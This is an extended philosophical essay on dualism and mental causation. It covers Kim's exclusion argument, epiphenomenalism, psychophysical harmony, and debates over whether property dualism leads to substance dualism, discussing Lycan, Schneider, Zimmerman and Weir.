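Physicalists can meet the worry about causal language by dropping the word "cause" and saying instead that the earlier physical state of the world, together with the laws of physics, fixes the chances of every later physical event. If that is true, a non-physical pain makes no difference to the chance that the arm will move. Physicalists need no more than this against interactionists, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's account is consistent with it, since they accept physical determinism. But the argument's first premise, that experiences have physical effects, must then also be about making a difference to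 chances. A dualist who means something weaker by "effect" can accept both that experiences have physical effects and that the earlier physical state and the laws fix the chances.

### What to measure

The restated claim could be tested by recording from a neuron involved in starting movements, along with as many of its inputs as possible, while someone moves a hand whenever they like. Researchers would use some of the recordings to estimate how likely the neuron is to fire, given its inputs, and then check the estimate against the rest. An interactionist should expect the neuron to fire more often than estimated just before the person decides to move. The excess should disappear under deep anesthesia and during reflexes.

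At first, an excess would probably mean only that the researchers had missed some inputs, since a neuron can have thousands. If the excess stayed the same size while the recordings improved, that would count in favor of interactionism. If it kept shrinking toward zero, or if a purely physical model predicted the firing throughout the brain of an animal we believe is conscious, that would count against interactionism.

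Interactionists could make the test fairer by saying in advance how large an effect they expect. Cucu says that minds slightly alter activity that is already under way, but he gives no figure. Without one, any failure to find the effect only lowers the upper limit on its strength. A property dualist like Chalmers, who accepts closure, expects the researchers to find nothing, as a physicalist does.

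## Whether experience causes behaviour if physics is closed

If researchers recorded every neuron involved in a movement and found no unexplained firing, dualists would have to say what, if anything, pain causes. Kim thought that dualism left pain nothing to cause, and that many physicalists faced the same problem.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's argument is easiest to follow as a diagram. At the bottom left of a page, write *P*, the nerve activity that goes with the pain of a burn. Directly above it, write *M*, the pain itself. At the bottom right, write *B*, the arm's movement toward the cold tap. (The reflex that jerks the hand away can begin before any pain, so it is better to leave it out.)

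A vertical line between *P* and *M* shows that the pain depends on the nerve activity. An arrow along the bottom, from *P* to *B*, shows that the nerve activity is sufficient for the movement, as closure implies. A diagonal arrow from *M* down to *B* shows the common-sense view that the pain causes the movement. But *P* is already sufficient for *B*, so *M* seems to contribute nothing further.

The pain also cannot cause other mental states without causing physical events. Suppose it causes a dread of stoves, and the dread depends on later nerve activity. Kim thought the pain could produce the dread only by producing that nerve activity, for which *P* is already sufficient.

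Kim aimed this argument mainly at other physicalists. Nonreductive physicalists deny that pain is identical to any one kind of nerve activity. If they are right, *M* and *P* are still two things, and *P* still leaves *M* with nothing to cause. *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim rejected nonreductive physicalism because he thought there are mental causes. The extra arrow avoids this problem only if *M* and *P* are the same thing, and Kim denied that they are when *M* is the felt quality of pain.

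Many nonreductive physicalists answer that Kim's argument would also rule out ordinary causes such as hurricanes. A hurricane is not identical to any one arrangement of air and water, and the motions of the molecules are sufficient to flatten a house, but the hurricane still flattens it. Both can be causes because the hurricane is nothing over and above the molecules. A dualist can't say this about pain, which dualists hold is something over and above the physical, so even philosophers who think Kim's argument fails against nonreductive physicalism often think it succeeds against dualism.

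### Causes that make a difference

The philosopher of science James Woodward offers another way to resist the argument. On his account, roughly, one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first. Stephen Yablo's example shows why this matters. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card and would have ignored a green one, so it was the card's being red that made the difference.

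In *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, List and Menzies (2008) use this idea to test Kim's assumption that a property can't cause an effect if it depends on a physical property that is already sufficient for that effect. They conclude that the assumption holds in some cases and fails in others. At the stove, the pain made the difference to whether the person reached for the tap, rather than the exact pattern of firing. If a few different neurons had fired, the person would probably still have been in pain and still have reached, but without the pain they would not have.

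Kim thought that a cause must generate its effect, and a property can make a difference without generating anything. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, reply that Kim's dilemma confuses causation with the way one physical state determines the next. But they stay neutral about felt qualities considered by themselves, so their account doesn't settle the dualist's question of whether the feeling of pain causes anything.

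List and Stoljar (2017), in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, argue that dualists too can resist Kim's exclusion argument. They claim that on one reading of "distinct", as applied to mental and physical properties, the dualist can deny the exclusion principle, and that on another the argument is unpersuasive.

A dualist who takes this line has to say what would have happened without the pain. If we keep the psychophysical laws fixed, a person without the pain would have lacked the nerve activity that produces it, and would not have reached for the tap. If we instead keep the nerve activity fixed and remove only the pain, the arm would still have moved. Physicalists can dismiss this second situation as impossible, but most dualists think it is possible, because it is a zombie's situation.

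A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but it does not cause the storm, because gluing the needle in place would not stop the storm. A dualist can reply that pain cannot be tested this way, since the laws of nature forbid removing it while leaving the nerve activity unchanged. That would allow us to call pain a cause, but only in a sense that an epiphenomenalist could accept.

### From Huxley's frogs to Jackson's film

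Dualists who accept closure and Kim's reasoning arrive at epiphenomenalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a fall-back position, which people tend to adopt because they have ruled out the alternatives. Huxley, though, thought he had direct evidence for it. In 1874 he described a frog whose spinal cord had been cut, so that it presumably felt nothing in its legs. When acid was put on its side, the frog wiped it off with the nearest foot, and if that foot was held down, it eventually used the other one. Huxley concluded that even purposeful movements need no feeling. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine that drives it.

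The frog shows that some useful movements happen without feeling, but it doesn't show that feeling never contributes to useful movements. The case for epiphenomenalism today therefore rests on the claim that physics is closed and on the arguments that experience is non-physical.

Epiphenomenalism has to overcome the strong impression that pain makes people cry out. Jackson replied in 1982 that we get this impression from seeing one thing regularly follow another, and that such evidence can mislead. In a film, the image of a fist meets the image of a jaw, and the jaw moves. The images do not affect each other, because the projector produces both. Similarly, the brain might produce first the pain and then the cry. This is a good reply to the appeal to common sense, but epiphenomenalists still have to accept that a brain can produce something non-physical, which is no easier to understand than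 how something non-physical could move a brain.

### Other people's pain, and one's own

A person knows about their own pain by having it, and normally explains other people's cries and winces by supposing that they are in pain too. Epiphenomenalists can't use this explanation, because they think nerve activity explains the behaviour completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why a person should not then suspect that only their own brain produces feelings.

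An epiphenomenalist can answer by appealing to laws instead of behaviour. I have often found that a certain kind of injury, with its effects on my nerves, comes with pain. If a basic law connects those effects to the pain, it should apply to every similar brain. A law that applied only to me would have to mention one particular person, and no known basic law does that. This reply works well for other human beings but much less well for an octopus, because my own case doesn't tell me which features of my nerve activity the law is about.

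The more serious difficulty is explaining how I know about my own experiences. If pain has no effects, it does not cause me to say "That hurts", and the burning sensation I had last year left no trace in my memory. Epiphenomenalists reply that the accompanying nerve activity left a trace, and that the memory is accurate because the laws tie this activity to pain.

This faces the problem that made Jackson give up his comparison with newspapers. We learn which things occur together only through things that affect us. Illusionists use the same problem in their debunking argument. An epiphenomenalist has to say that we know our own experiences in a special way that does not require them to affect us. That may be true of a pain someone is feeling now, but it is harder to believe of a pain that ended a year ago.

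### James's argument from evolution

William James argued in 1890 that evolution gives us reason to think feelings have effects. Starvation, suffocation and burns are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. He remarked that an animal whose enjoyment of suffocation led it to keep its head under water would live "four or five minutes". But if feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have favored animals with suitable feelings, and burns could just as easily have been pleasant.

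In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch distinguishes this argument from a simpler one by Karl Popper, who reasoned that a useless mind could not have evolved. Popper was wrong because evolution produces many useless by-products. Jackson's example was the weight of the polar bear's coat, a by-product of the coat evolving to be warm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a thick coat is almost bound to be heavy, whereas nothing in physics implies that nerve activity should hurt. But evolution doesn't have to explain the basic laws. If a law connects a kind of nerve activity with pain, animals that evolve that activity will also feel pain, so the by-product reply is enough to answer Popper.

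It does not answer James, who was asking why each feeling suits its cause. William Robinson and Joseph Corabi have replied that James's own view, interactionism, leaves this unexplained too. Interactionism implies that pain has effects, but not that it makes animals avoid things. If pain had made animals approach whatever caused it, natural selection would have favored animals that felt agony when they ate and pleasure when they were burned. Interactionists can add that pain does cause avoidance, but epiphenomenalists can just as easily add that pain accompanies the nerve activity that causes avoidance. A similar question arises for physicalists who think that only investigation can reveal which physical state pain is.

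Mørch thinks her phenomenal powers view does better. On this view, pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels, and that feeling could not have had the opposite effect. She imagines Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and does not know that other people avoid it. Maya is cured and then steps on a nail. Mørch argues that Maya could predict from this one experience that anyone who feels this way will try to make the feeling stop, unless they have some other motive. If so, natural selection would favor animals that feel pain when something harms them, which would answer James's question.

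Some patients with pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but do not mind it. Mørch replies that their pain probably feels different because it lacks the unpleasant part of ordinary pain. A more important limitation is that her view predicts only what people will try to do, so she has to assume separately that trying usually leads to the right movements. Her view also rules out epiphenomenalism, so a dualist who accepts closure can't adopt it without finding some other way for pain to act. Russellian monists can adopt it more easily because they place experience, or something that gives rise to it, inside the matter that physics describes.

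### Psychophysical harmony

James's question is one instance of a more general puzzle. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett begin by assuming that dualism and closure are both true. Natural selection can explain why burns cause a brain state that makes people pull away. It can't explain why the psychophysical laws connect that state with pain, a feeling that gives people a good reason to pull away, because selection has no influence on basic laws. The laws could apparently have switched pain and pleasure. People would then have behaved exactly as they do now, avoiding what they enjoyed and seeking out what caused them pain.

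*Consciousness and Coincidence* (Pautz 2020) describes a world in which oranges taste like rotten flesh, but people gobble them up and say "they taste great". In another example, every brain state produces the same lukewarm sensation, as if the person were lying in a pool, and nobody sees or hears anything. Scientists in that world would still write the same books about color vision as ours do. Pautz asks why the actual laws match feelings to behavior so well.

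The match extends to what people say about their experiences. Cutter and Crummett grant that some of this is easy to explain. If tomatoes looked green to everyone, "red" would probably have meant that look, and people would still have been right to call tomatoes red. But people also say that red looks more like orange than like green, and this would have been false if, under different laws, they had experienced only a buzzing noise.

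An epiphenomenalist may reply that brain states cause both the experience and the report, so we should expect them to occur together. Cutter and Crummett answer with two machines that print words and make sounds. One makes a crunching sound when it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz when it prints "LOUD". The other makes a high sound with "HIGH" and a loud sound with "LOUD". A common cause inside each machine would explain why certain words go with certain sounds, but not why the second machine's words correctly describe its sounds. This objection is stronger than the general complaint that experience does not cause reports, because it identifies what the common cause fails to explain.

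Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is strong evidence for God, who would have a reason to choose harmonious laws. They illustrate the reasoning with made-up numbers. Suppose that atheism starts out ten times as probable as theism, and that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists. The new odds of theism against atheism are

1/10 × 50 = 5,

so theism is now five times as probable. They add that the same evidence might instead support some other view on which the universe aims at what is valuable.

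The figure of 50 is hard to assess because, even if most conceivable laws are disharmonious, nobody knows how probable each one was. Cutter and Crummett's better argument is that the simplest laws would be disharmonious, such as a law that gave every physical state the same buzzing sensation. Closure also causes trouble for their explanation. If pain has no effect on behavior, God could have attached a mild discomfort to the nerve activity that now comes with agony, and people would have protected themselves just as well. Cutter and Crummett would have to say that a close match between feeling and behavior is worth the extra suffering.

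Other replies try to remove the coincidence without God.

If pain is bad because we avoid it, then any feeling that went with avoidance would have been bad, so it isn't luck that the feeling we avoid is a bad one. Against this, Cutter and Crummett ask us to imagine a bodiless mind with exactly the experience of someone under torture. It can't avoid anything, but its experience still seems terrible.

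**Pain is a brain state.** Pautz points out that the puzzle requires two things that match, and identity theorists believe in only one. Cutter and Crummett answer that a functionalist who hasn't yet looked at the evidence knows only that pain is some functional state, and couldn't predict that this state would cause avoidance. They compare the functionalist to a visitor to an island who is fairly sure that its boulders are too heavy for people to move. On finding the boulders in a neat circle, the visitor should conclude that people moved them after all. This argument doesn't affect a priori physicalists, who think that avoidance is part of what "pain" means. It has some force against other physicalists, though they can reply that there was never any real chance of pain being something else.

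**We could not have found ourselves in a disharmonious world.** Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, supposes that all possible worlds exist, or at least very many. Only minds whose experiences seem complete and reliable could take science or philosophy seriously, so we should expect ours to seem that way. This may explain why we have the experience of seeing an apple when an apple is there. It does much less to explain why burns hurt, since people whose pleasures and pains were reversed could apparently still do science.

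**Most minds are not harmonious.** Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, compares human beings to the winner of a lottery. A win is less puzzling if many people bought tickets. Similarly, harmony is less puzzling if there are conscious subjects throughout nature and most of them have experiences that don't fit their behaviour. But this requires believing in an enormous number of minds, perhaps including those of particles or stars, for which we have no other evidence.

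**The basic laws involve reasons.** It might be a basic law that each brain state produces whichever feeling best justifies the behavior that brain state causes. Cutter and Crummett note that such a law is compatible with closure. It would explain harmony directly, but we could still ask why such a law exists, when no other known basic law involves what is good or reasonable.

Each of these replies has drawbacks for a dualist. Still, the puzzle does not favor interactionism over epiphenomenalism as clearly as James hoped. Pautz suggests interactionists could say that behavior responds to the reasons feelings provide. They would then need a law to that effect, and Saad asks why that law holds when so many others could have.

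### Two causes for one movement

A dualist who wants pain to have effects without giving up closure could say that the arm's movement has two sufficient causes, the nerve activity and the pain. Eugene Mills defends this view. He considers the objection that a cause must contribute something to its effect, and that closure leaves the pain nothing to contribute.

Mills replies that a sufficient cause need not explain every feature of its effect. A rock that hits a window is sufficient to break it, but if this is the third breakage in the house that year, the earlier breakages explain why it is the third. So something other than an event's sufficient cause can help to explain what the event is like.

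The example gives Mills little support. Whether a breakage is the third depends on how it relates to other events, but dualists want pain to help cause the arm's movement, not its relation to earlier movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Mills's opponents could restrict their principle to an event's intrinsic features, such as the arm's speed and direction. The physical cause seems to determine all such features.

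Kim also objected that if pain is sufficient for the movement, it should be able to produce the movement even without the nerve activity. A physical event would then occur without a sufficient physical cause, so closure would hold in the actual world only because pain never acts alone. A dualist can accept this, since the laws never allow pain without the nerve activity, but it means that pain has a causal power that never operates alone. Harmony also remains unexplained because, as Saad points out, the physical causes would have produced the same behavior whatever feelings accompanied them.

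### Lowe's hidden links

Lowe proposed one chain of causes instead of two. In his view, some brain events produce their usual effects only through a mental state. The nerve activity causes the pain, and the pain causes the arm to move. Since the pain occurs at the same moment as the nerve activity, scientists would detect no delay, and physical events would follow one another as physics leads us to expect. This is compatible with the looser form of closure, on which each physical event has a sufficient physical cause. It conflicts with Papineau's stricter form, on which physical laws alone must account for each physical event.

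The usual objection is that Lowe's view requires an extraordinary coincidence, because the pain must always have exactly the effect that the nerve activity would have had without it. Lowe answered that it may make no sense to speak of coincidence where basic causal laws are concerned.

Ralph Weir objects to Lowe's theory on grounds of simplicity rather than coincidence. When two theories explain the same facts, we normally prefer the simpler one. Epiphenomenalism predicts the same movements as Lowe's theory without the extra links, so Weir thinks a dualist who accepts the evidence for closure should prefer epiphenomenalism.

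Lowe could reply that his theory also explains how pain can cause people to say that they are in pain. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, because the pain has to produce whatever words we would expect from physics alone. A different feeling in its place would have had to produce the same words, so people's reports would have a mental cause but be no more sensitive to how the pain feels than they are on the epiphenomenalist's view. Weir's objection therefore seems right, unless there is an independent reason to think that pain must be a cause.

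### What changes if there is a soul

Lycan argues that most of the standard objections to substance dualism count equally against property dualism. Nearly everything in the debate about closure also applies to both views. Kim's diagram looks the same whether *M* is a state of a soul or a non-physical property of a brain. If a basic law could let a non-physical property of the brain affect neurons, a similar law could let a soul affect them. Both kinds of dualist can adopt Mills's and Lowe's proposals, and Gómez-Torrente presents the puzzle about harmony as a puzzle for both.

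| Problem, if closure is true | For a substance dualist | For a property dualist |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The soul's states have nothing left to do | The brain's non-physical properties have nothing left to do |
| Evolution | Must account for souls as well as feelings | Must account for feelings only |
| Other minds | Do other bodies have souls? | Do other brains have experiences? |
| Reports and harmony | Why do the soul's feelings fit what the body does and says? | Why do the brain's feelings fit what the body does and says? |
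| Action | A person who is a soul moves nothing | A person who is a living body still moves things |

Lycan allows that evolution gives property dualism a slight advantage, since it is easier to imagine strange properties arising in a complex brain than entirely new things. He adds that souls could be useful to an animal if they affected its body, but if physics is closed, a substance dualist can't claim this without relying on arguments like those of Mills or Lowe.

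The two views differ most over who acts. For an epiphenomenalist who is a property dualist, the person at the stove is a living body. She turns on the cold tap because of events in her brain, and the painfulness of her pain contributes nothing. If she is instead a soul without physical effects, her body turns on the tap and she only experiences it. Followers of the Samkhya school could accept that, because they took the soul to be pure awareness. Swinburne could say that she acts through her body, since he thinks a living person includes one. But if Descartes is right that a person is a mind that decides and acts, closure would mean that nobody has ever moved a hand.

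## Whether property dualism leads to substance dualism

If the painfulness of a burn is a non-physical property, it is natural to ask what has that property. Most property dualists answer that an ordinary physical thing does, either the brain or the whole living person. Schneider (2009), in *Why Property Dualists Must Reject Physicalism About Substance*, quotes a textbook in which Kim wrote that "Dualism is no longer a dualism of two sorts of substances" but one of two sorts of properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers began to distinguish the two dualisms routinely in about the 1970s. By the early years of this century, the widely accepted opinion was that property dualism deserved serious attention and substance dualism did not. (Howard Robinson and Ralph Weir, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, both reject this opinion.)

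Weir (2024), in *Property Dualism Implies Substance Dualism*, finds that property dualists seldom explain why they accept non-physical properties but reject non-physical substances. When they do, they usually say that nobody can explain how a soul would act on a body. But Chalmers and Kim both admit that it is just as hard to explain how a non-physical property would act on a body. Rejecting non-physical substances therefore needs some other support, most obviously from the property dualist's account of what has experiences.

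### Hume's bundle of perceptions

A property dualist could avoid souls by denying that experiences belong to anything. Hume reported that whenever he looked inward for himself, he came upon "some particular perception or other", such as heat, pain or pleasure, and never anything that had the perceptions. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions. On this view, a burning pain, the sight of a stove and the sound of a cry together form a mind, and nothing else feels, sees or hears. Hume later wrote that he was dissatisfied with this theory, though it isn't clear why.

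John Foster, a substance dualist, replied that we are aware of ourselves in our experiences, though never apart from them. On his view, someone in pain is aware of the pain as a state they are in, and so is aware of themselves. Berkeley held a similar view, as did the Nyaya school in ancient India, in reply to the Buddhists. A follower of Hume will say that Foster has described a pain and then added an owner, and it is hard to see how introspection could decide between the two views.

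Other critics have tried to refute the theory outright. The physicalist D. M. Armstrong objected that if a mind is made of experiences as a house is made of bricks, an experience should be able to exist alone, as a brick can. Hume accepted that it could, but most philosophers find the idea of a pain with nobody in pain absurd. E. J. Lowe argued that we can't say which pain we are talking about without saying whose it is. If two people have exactly similar burns, there are two pains because there are two people. Lowe concluded that nobody can explain what a person is by starting from experiences, since experiences depend on persons for their identity.

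The encyclopedia points out that a bundle theorist needn't agree with Hume that a perception could exist outside its mind. Perhaps a pain is the particular pain it is because of the other experiences in its bundle. That would answer both Armstrong and Lowe without adding an owner of the experiences. But the bundle theorist must then say what makes experiences part of the same bundle. Derek Parfit and Barry Dainton appeal to co-consciousness, the relation between experiences that someone has together, such as when a woman sees a book fall on her foot, hears the thud and feels the pain. We do seem to be aware of this relation, although Hume thought that we never perceive a real connection between distinct things.

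Co-consciousness fits sights and sounds better than it fits deciding or paying attention, which seem to be things that someone does. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, also doubts that we can do without subjects. He defines phenomenal properties as properties that characterize what it is like to be a subject, and says that properties presumably need bearers. He adds that rejecting subjects would still leave panpsychists with the combination problem, since they would have to explain how several streams of experience could add up to a new one.

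Even if the bundle theory is true, it may not save a property dualist from substance dualism. Weir quotes a passage in which Hume says that perceptions need nothing else to support their existence, and are therefore substances if that is what "substance" means. Descartes defined substance this way, and by his definition Hume's theory replaces one non-physical substance in each person with a great many. The theory eliminates souls only in the sense of single things that persist through change.

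Souls do not automatically explain the unity of experience either. If a soul is made of stuff with its own structure, it is unclear why that stuff should support a unified experience any better than matter does. Foster thought it was a mistake to ask what a subject is made of, because we know what a subject is by being one. He may be right, but this does not help people who, like Hume, look inward and find no subject.

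### Is a thing that feels wholly physical?

Schneider argues that someone who believes in non-physical properties can't comfortably say that all things are physical. She begins with the bundle theory, according to which any object, such as a tomato, is nothing more than its properties. Bertrand Russell thought that a basic relation called compresence ties these properties together. It holds between any two properties of the same object, and the bundle is complete when no further property is compresent with all those already in it.

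Now suppose the burning feeling is a property as basic as mass. If an object is just its properties, Schneider asks, why should a bundle that includes this feeling count as physical? There might be two bundles, one of physical properties and one of experiences, with laws of nature connecting them. Or there might be a single hybrid bundle, but it would not be wholly physical.

A property dualist can answer that experience is an accidental property of the brain, one the brain could lack and still be what it is. Schneider finds this answer strange, because property dualists treat experience as basic, like mass and charge, and mass and charge determine what kind of particle something is. But a basic property need not determine what kind of thing has it. In classical physics, an electron's position is also basic, and it does not make the electron an electron.

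On the other standard theory, an object also includes a substratum, the bare bearer of its properties. If the brain's substratum were physical, the brain might count as physical whatever other properties it had. Schneider replies that nothing about a substratum could make it physical. If substrata differ only in being different individuals, they have no nature that could be physical or non-physical. If each has a unique inner nature, that nature can't make it physical, because being physical is something that many things have in common. An object is therefore physical only because of its properties, so the substratum doesn't settle whether the brain is physical.

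Schneider also has an argument that does not depend on either theory. God could make brains just by settling the physical facts but, according to property dualists, would have to add experience to make minds. A zombie would have a brain but, Schneider thinks, no mind. So brains can exist without experience and minds cannot, and it seems to follow that a mind is not a brain.

Weir points out that this reasoning assumes that a mind is a substance. A property dualist can deny this by treating the word "mind" like the word "student". A person can exist without being enrolled, and nobody can be a student without being enrolled, but "student" is just a word for a person who is enrolled, not for a second thing. "Mind" may similarly be a word for a brain that has experiences, in which case a zombie's brain would not be a mind, although ours are.

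Schneider returns to Leibniz's mill in her last argument. Property dualists say that nothing we could find by walking around inside a brain would explain experience. She thinks they should conclude that a brain is the wrong sort of thing to have experiences, and she compares this to Alvin Plantinga's remark that a number isn't the sort of thing that could weigh five pounds. But we can see why a number has no weight, whereas we only fail to see why a brain should have experiences. Chalmers responds to that failure by positing a basic law, and such a law can connect a property with a brain as easily as with a soul.

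Schneider is right that a brain with fundamental experiential properties is not wholly physical, and property dualists should stop saying that it is. She counts such a hybrid as a non-physical substance, but it isn't much like a soul, since it has weight and could not leave the body. She also sketches an alternative, "Naturalistic Substance Dualism", in which the brain produces a separate bundle of experiences, located where the brain is, according to psychophysical laws. This isn't much like traditional substance dualism either. She argues that it raises no problem about mental causation that property dualists don't already have.

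### Brains with blurry edges

In *Robinson's Regress Argument from Vagueness to Dualism*, Zimmerman (2020) asks which physical thing could have a basic property. He calls brains and human bodies "garden variety objects", meaning material things that we mark off by their noticeable edges and by functions that matter to us. For some atoms near a brain's surface, there is no fact about whether they belong to the brain, so it has no exact mass or electric charge.

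An electron has an exact charge. David Lewis called the most basic properties, such as charge, "perfectly natural". Things that share such a property are exactly alike in one respect, and a list of which things have which of these properties would describe the world completely. Being a mammal is far less natural, since two mammals may resemble each other only loosely. If experience is as basic as charge, Zimmerman expects whatever has it to be an exact object too, and no brain or body is exact. He doesn't think having parts is the problem, because the universe as a whole may well have an exact mass.

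In 2010 Zimmerman developed this into an argument for souls, which Weir summarizes. Many philosophers think vagueness comes from language. Billions of slightly different lumps of matter inside a skull could equally well be called "the brain", and nobody has decided which of them the word refers to. If pain belonged to the brain, a basic law of nature would depend on a word whose reference we have never settled. So the property dualist needs pain to belong to an object with exact boundaries. That object could be a single special particle, but neuroscientists have found no unusual particle in the brain and no central place where one might sit. It could also be something larger, but nobody has discovered such an object. Zimmerman thinks these candidates are so speculative that a soul is no less plausible.

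The argument is weaker than it looks, because substance dualists need exact laws too. If the brain produces a soul, as Hasker thinks, a basic law has to specify which arrangements of nerve cells are enough to produce one, and that law can't depend on how we use the word "brain" either. Zimmerman's view does have one advantage. If a billion overlapping lumps all meet the condition for pain, a property dualist seems to be left with a billion sufferers instead of one, whereas a substance dualist could say that the lumps jointly produce a single soul. To avoid this, a property dualist would have to add that the law applies to only one lump in each group, such as the one whose parts are most closely connected. That restriction is speculative, but no more speculative than the existence of a soul.

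Robinson draws a bolder conclusion from vagueness, that minds are not brains. He argues that vague things such as brains exist only because minds classify matter in certain ways, and that whatever does the classifying can't itself be a product of classification. Zimmerman agrees with the conclusion but thinks physicalists can reasonably resist the argument. Noticing the patterns in matter that we call brains or boulders requires a mind, but the patterns could exist without anyone noticing them.

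### Lycan's scorecard

Lycan goes through nine standard objections to souls and asks whether property dualism handles them any better than substance dualism does. He finds four differences, each of which he considers small. He then adds two objections that he thinks only property dualism faces.

| Objection | Which dualism does better, according to Lycan | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Souls are strange and explain nothing | Property dualism, slightly | We seem to be aware of mental properties but perhaps not of a soul |
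| The mind depends on the brain | Property dualism, slightly | It doesn't suggest that a mind could exist without a body |
| Nothing pairs a soul with one body | Property dualism, slightly | The problem does not arise for a brain's own properties |
| Evolution could not produce souls | Property dualism, slightly | It is easier to imagine new properties arising than new things |
| Interaction | Neither | A non-physical property is no better able to move neurons |
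| Souls are not in space | Neither | If we can locate non-physical properties in brains, we can locate souls in heads |
| The laws of physics | Neither | Both views posit non-physical causes |
| Knowledge of other minds | Neither | Once mind and body interact, behavior is evidence on both views |
| What makes two souls distinct | Neither | Each soul could be the one that interacts with a particular body |
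| New properties emerge from matter | Substance dualism | A soul's mental properties do not arise from material parts |
| Knowledge of one's own mind | Substance dualism | A brain seems the wrong sort of thing to be acquainted with non-physical properties |

The objection about emergence is the more serious of the last two. If a brain has only physical parts, and pain is not just a matter of how they are arranged, then the brain has a property that its parts and their arrangement do not account for. An immaterial thing with immaterial properties presents no such puzzle, but we then have to ask where that thing came from. Lycan says this is a different question and doesn't provoke the same immediate sense of impossibility. He seems to underestimate the difficulty. If it is hard to see how nerve cells could produce a new property, it is at least as hard to see how they could produce a whole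 new thing. Only people who think souls come from somewhere else, such as God, avoid this problem, and they need a reason to believe in that source.

The problem of self-knowledge is hard to separate from the problem of interaction. Lycan suggests that a property dualist could treat beliefs as physical states of the brain and introspection as the brain's monitoring of itself. This monitoring could detect pain if pain affects the brain. If pain has no effects, property dualists face a problem, but so do substance dualists who accept causal closure and want to explain what people say about their experiences.

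Lycan's own opinion is that the two extra objections outweigh the four small advantages. He nevertheless offers a "magnanimous" verdict, that property dualism is perhaps a little better off. This is a change from his paper of three years earlier, in which Lycan wrote that property dualism must be more defensible because it is logically weaker. That argument needs care. Let *N* be the claim that some mental properties are non-physical, and *S* the claim that there are non-physical minds. If *S* implies *N*, then

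P(*N*) = P(*S*) + P(*N* and not *S*).

So *N* can't be less probable than *S*. But most people who call themselves property dualists accept *N* and deny *S*, and whether that combination is more probable than *S* depends on the objections, not on the equation.

Lycan compared the views only as theories, setting aside arguments that claim to prove one of them. He warned that anyone with a proof of non-physical properties should check whether a parallel proof would show that souls exist.

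### Weir's ghosts

Weir thinks there is a parallel proof. He begins with Descartes's definition of a substance as something that can exist by itself, and takes "by itself" to mean without anything over and above it. Properties don't seem to meet this standard. A desk's size can't exist without any shape, and a note's pitch can't exist without any loudness. D. C. Williams observed that a cat's smile, unlike its tail, could not exist without the rest of the cat.

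A property dualist can therefore say that pain is incomplete in the way a smile is. But if pain needed only something else non-physical to complete it, such as a subject, then the pain and the subject together would be a non-physical substance. To avoid such substances, the property dualist has to say that every pain needs something physical. Weir argues that no one who was persuaded by the zombie argument can say this. His reasoning, which he calls the parity argument in his book, is roughly as follows.

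1. We can conceive of a zombie world, with all our matter and no experience.
2. We can equally conceive of a ghost world, with all our experiences and no matter.
3. Whatever we can conceive in the relevant way is possible.
4. If a zombie world is possible, there are non-physical properties.
5. If a ghost world is possible, there are non-physical substances.
6. So anyone who accepts non-physical properties because of zombies should also accept non-physical substances.

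Descartes described a ghost world when he imagined a deceiver who gives him all his usual experiences although there is no physical world. If experience implied the existence of matter, we could refute this hypothesis just by thinking about our experiences, but no such refutation has won wide agreement. Weir notes that Chalmers himself denies that facts about the external world follow from facts about experience.

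Chalmers and Philip Goff reject Descartes's own argument from disembodiment because it uses the word "I". This word may refer to something whose nature we don't fully grasp, as "water" did before anyone knew about H2O. In that case, I might be able to conceive of existing without a body even if that is impossible. Weir avoids the problem by describing the ghost world without the word "I". Like the zombie argument, his description refers only to experiences and matter.

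Russellian monists can avoid Weir's conclusion. If the hidden nature of matter is experience, then a world with all our experiences would not lack matter, at least not in the sense his argument requires. Weir accepts this, but replies that their view is a form of panpsychism, not property dualism as people usually understand it.

### From possible ghosts to actual souls

Alex Moran, in a review of Weir's book, grants that property dualists who rely on the zombie argument should admit that ghosts are possible. He doubts that we can infer anything from this about what exists. A ghost world might contain only your ghost twin, which has all your experiences and no body. Your twin would be a non-physical substance, but it is merely possible, and property dualists never said that such substances were impossible.

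This objection works because steps 4 and 5 differ. Physicalists say that our physical facts make experience necessary, so a single possible exception refutes them. Property dualists say that, in our world, experience belongs to living bodies, and a ghost in some other possible world is not an exception to that.

Weir tries to extend the claim about the ghost to us, using the principle that whatever is possible for a thing is also possible for its exact duplicates. If your ghost twin could exist by itself, so could anything exactly like it. But you have a body, so you are not exactly like it. The principle applies only if some object here consists of your experiences alone, and a property dualist will say that the only object here is you, who have both experiences and physical properties such as weight.

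Moran concludes that Weir needs the further principle that if certain properties make up a substance in one possible world, they make one up wherever they occur. He says this is not obviously true, and an example from physics suggests it is false. There could presumably be a particle with exactly an electron's mass and spin but no electric charge. The principle would then imply that every electron contains an uncharged substance made up of its mass and spin. But an electron is one thing that has mass, spin and charge, and nobody thinks it contains another.

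Weir's 2024 paper suggests a reply, because it is about experiences themselves instead of ghost twins. If the pain you feel now could have existed without anything physical, then that pain, with whatever non-physical things it needs, already meets Descartes's definition, and nobody has to show that it makes up a separate object. But we conceive only of a world that contains pains exactly like yours, not necessarily your pain itself. Chalmers objected similarly to an argument of Kripke's, saying that our intuitions about whether the very same thing exists in another possible world are unreliable.

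Weir answers that this doubt would also undermine the zombie argument, since we could equally wonder whether a zombie world contains the very same matter as ours. But physicalists hold that any physical duplicate of our world must contain experience, whether or not it is made of the same particles. The zombie argument therefore needs only a duplicate of our world, while Weir's argument needs your actual pain and not just a duplicate of it.

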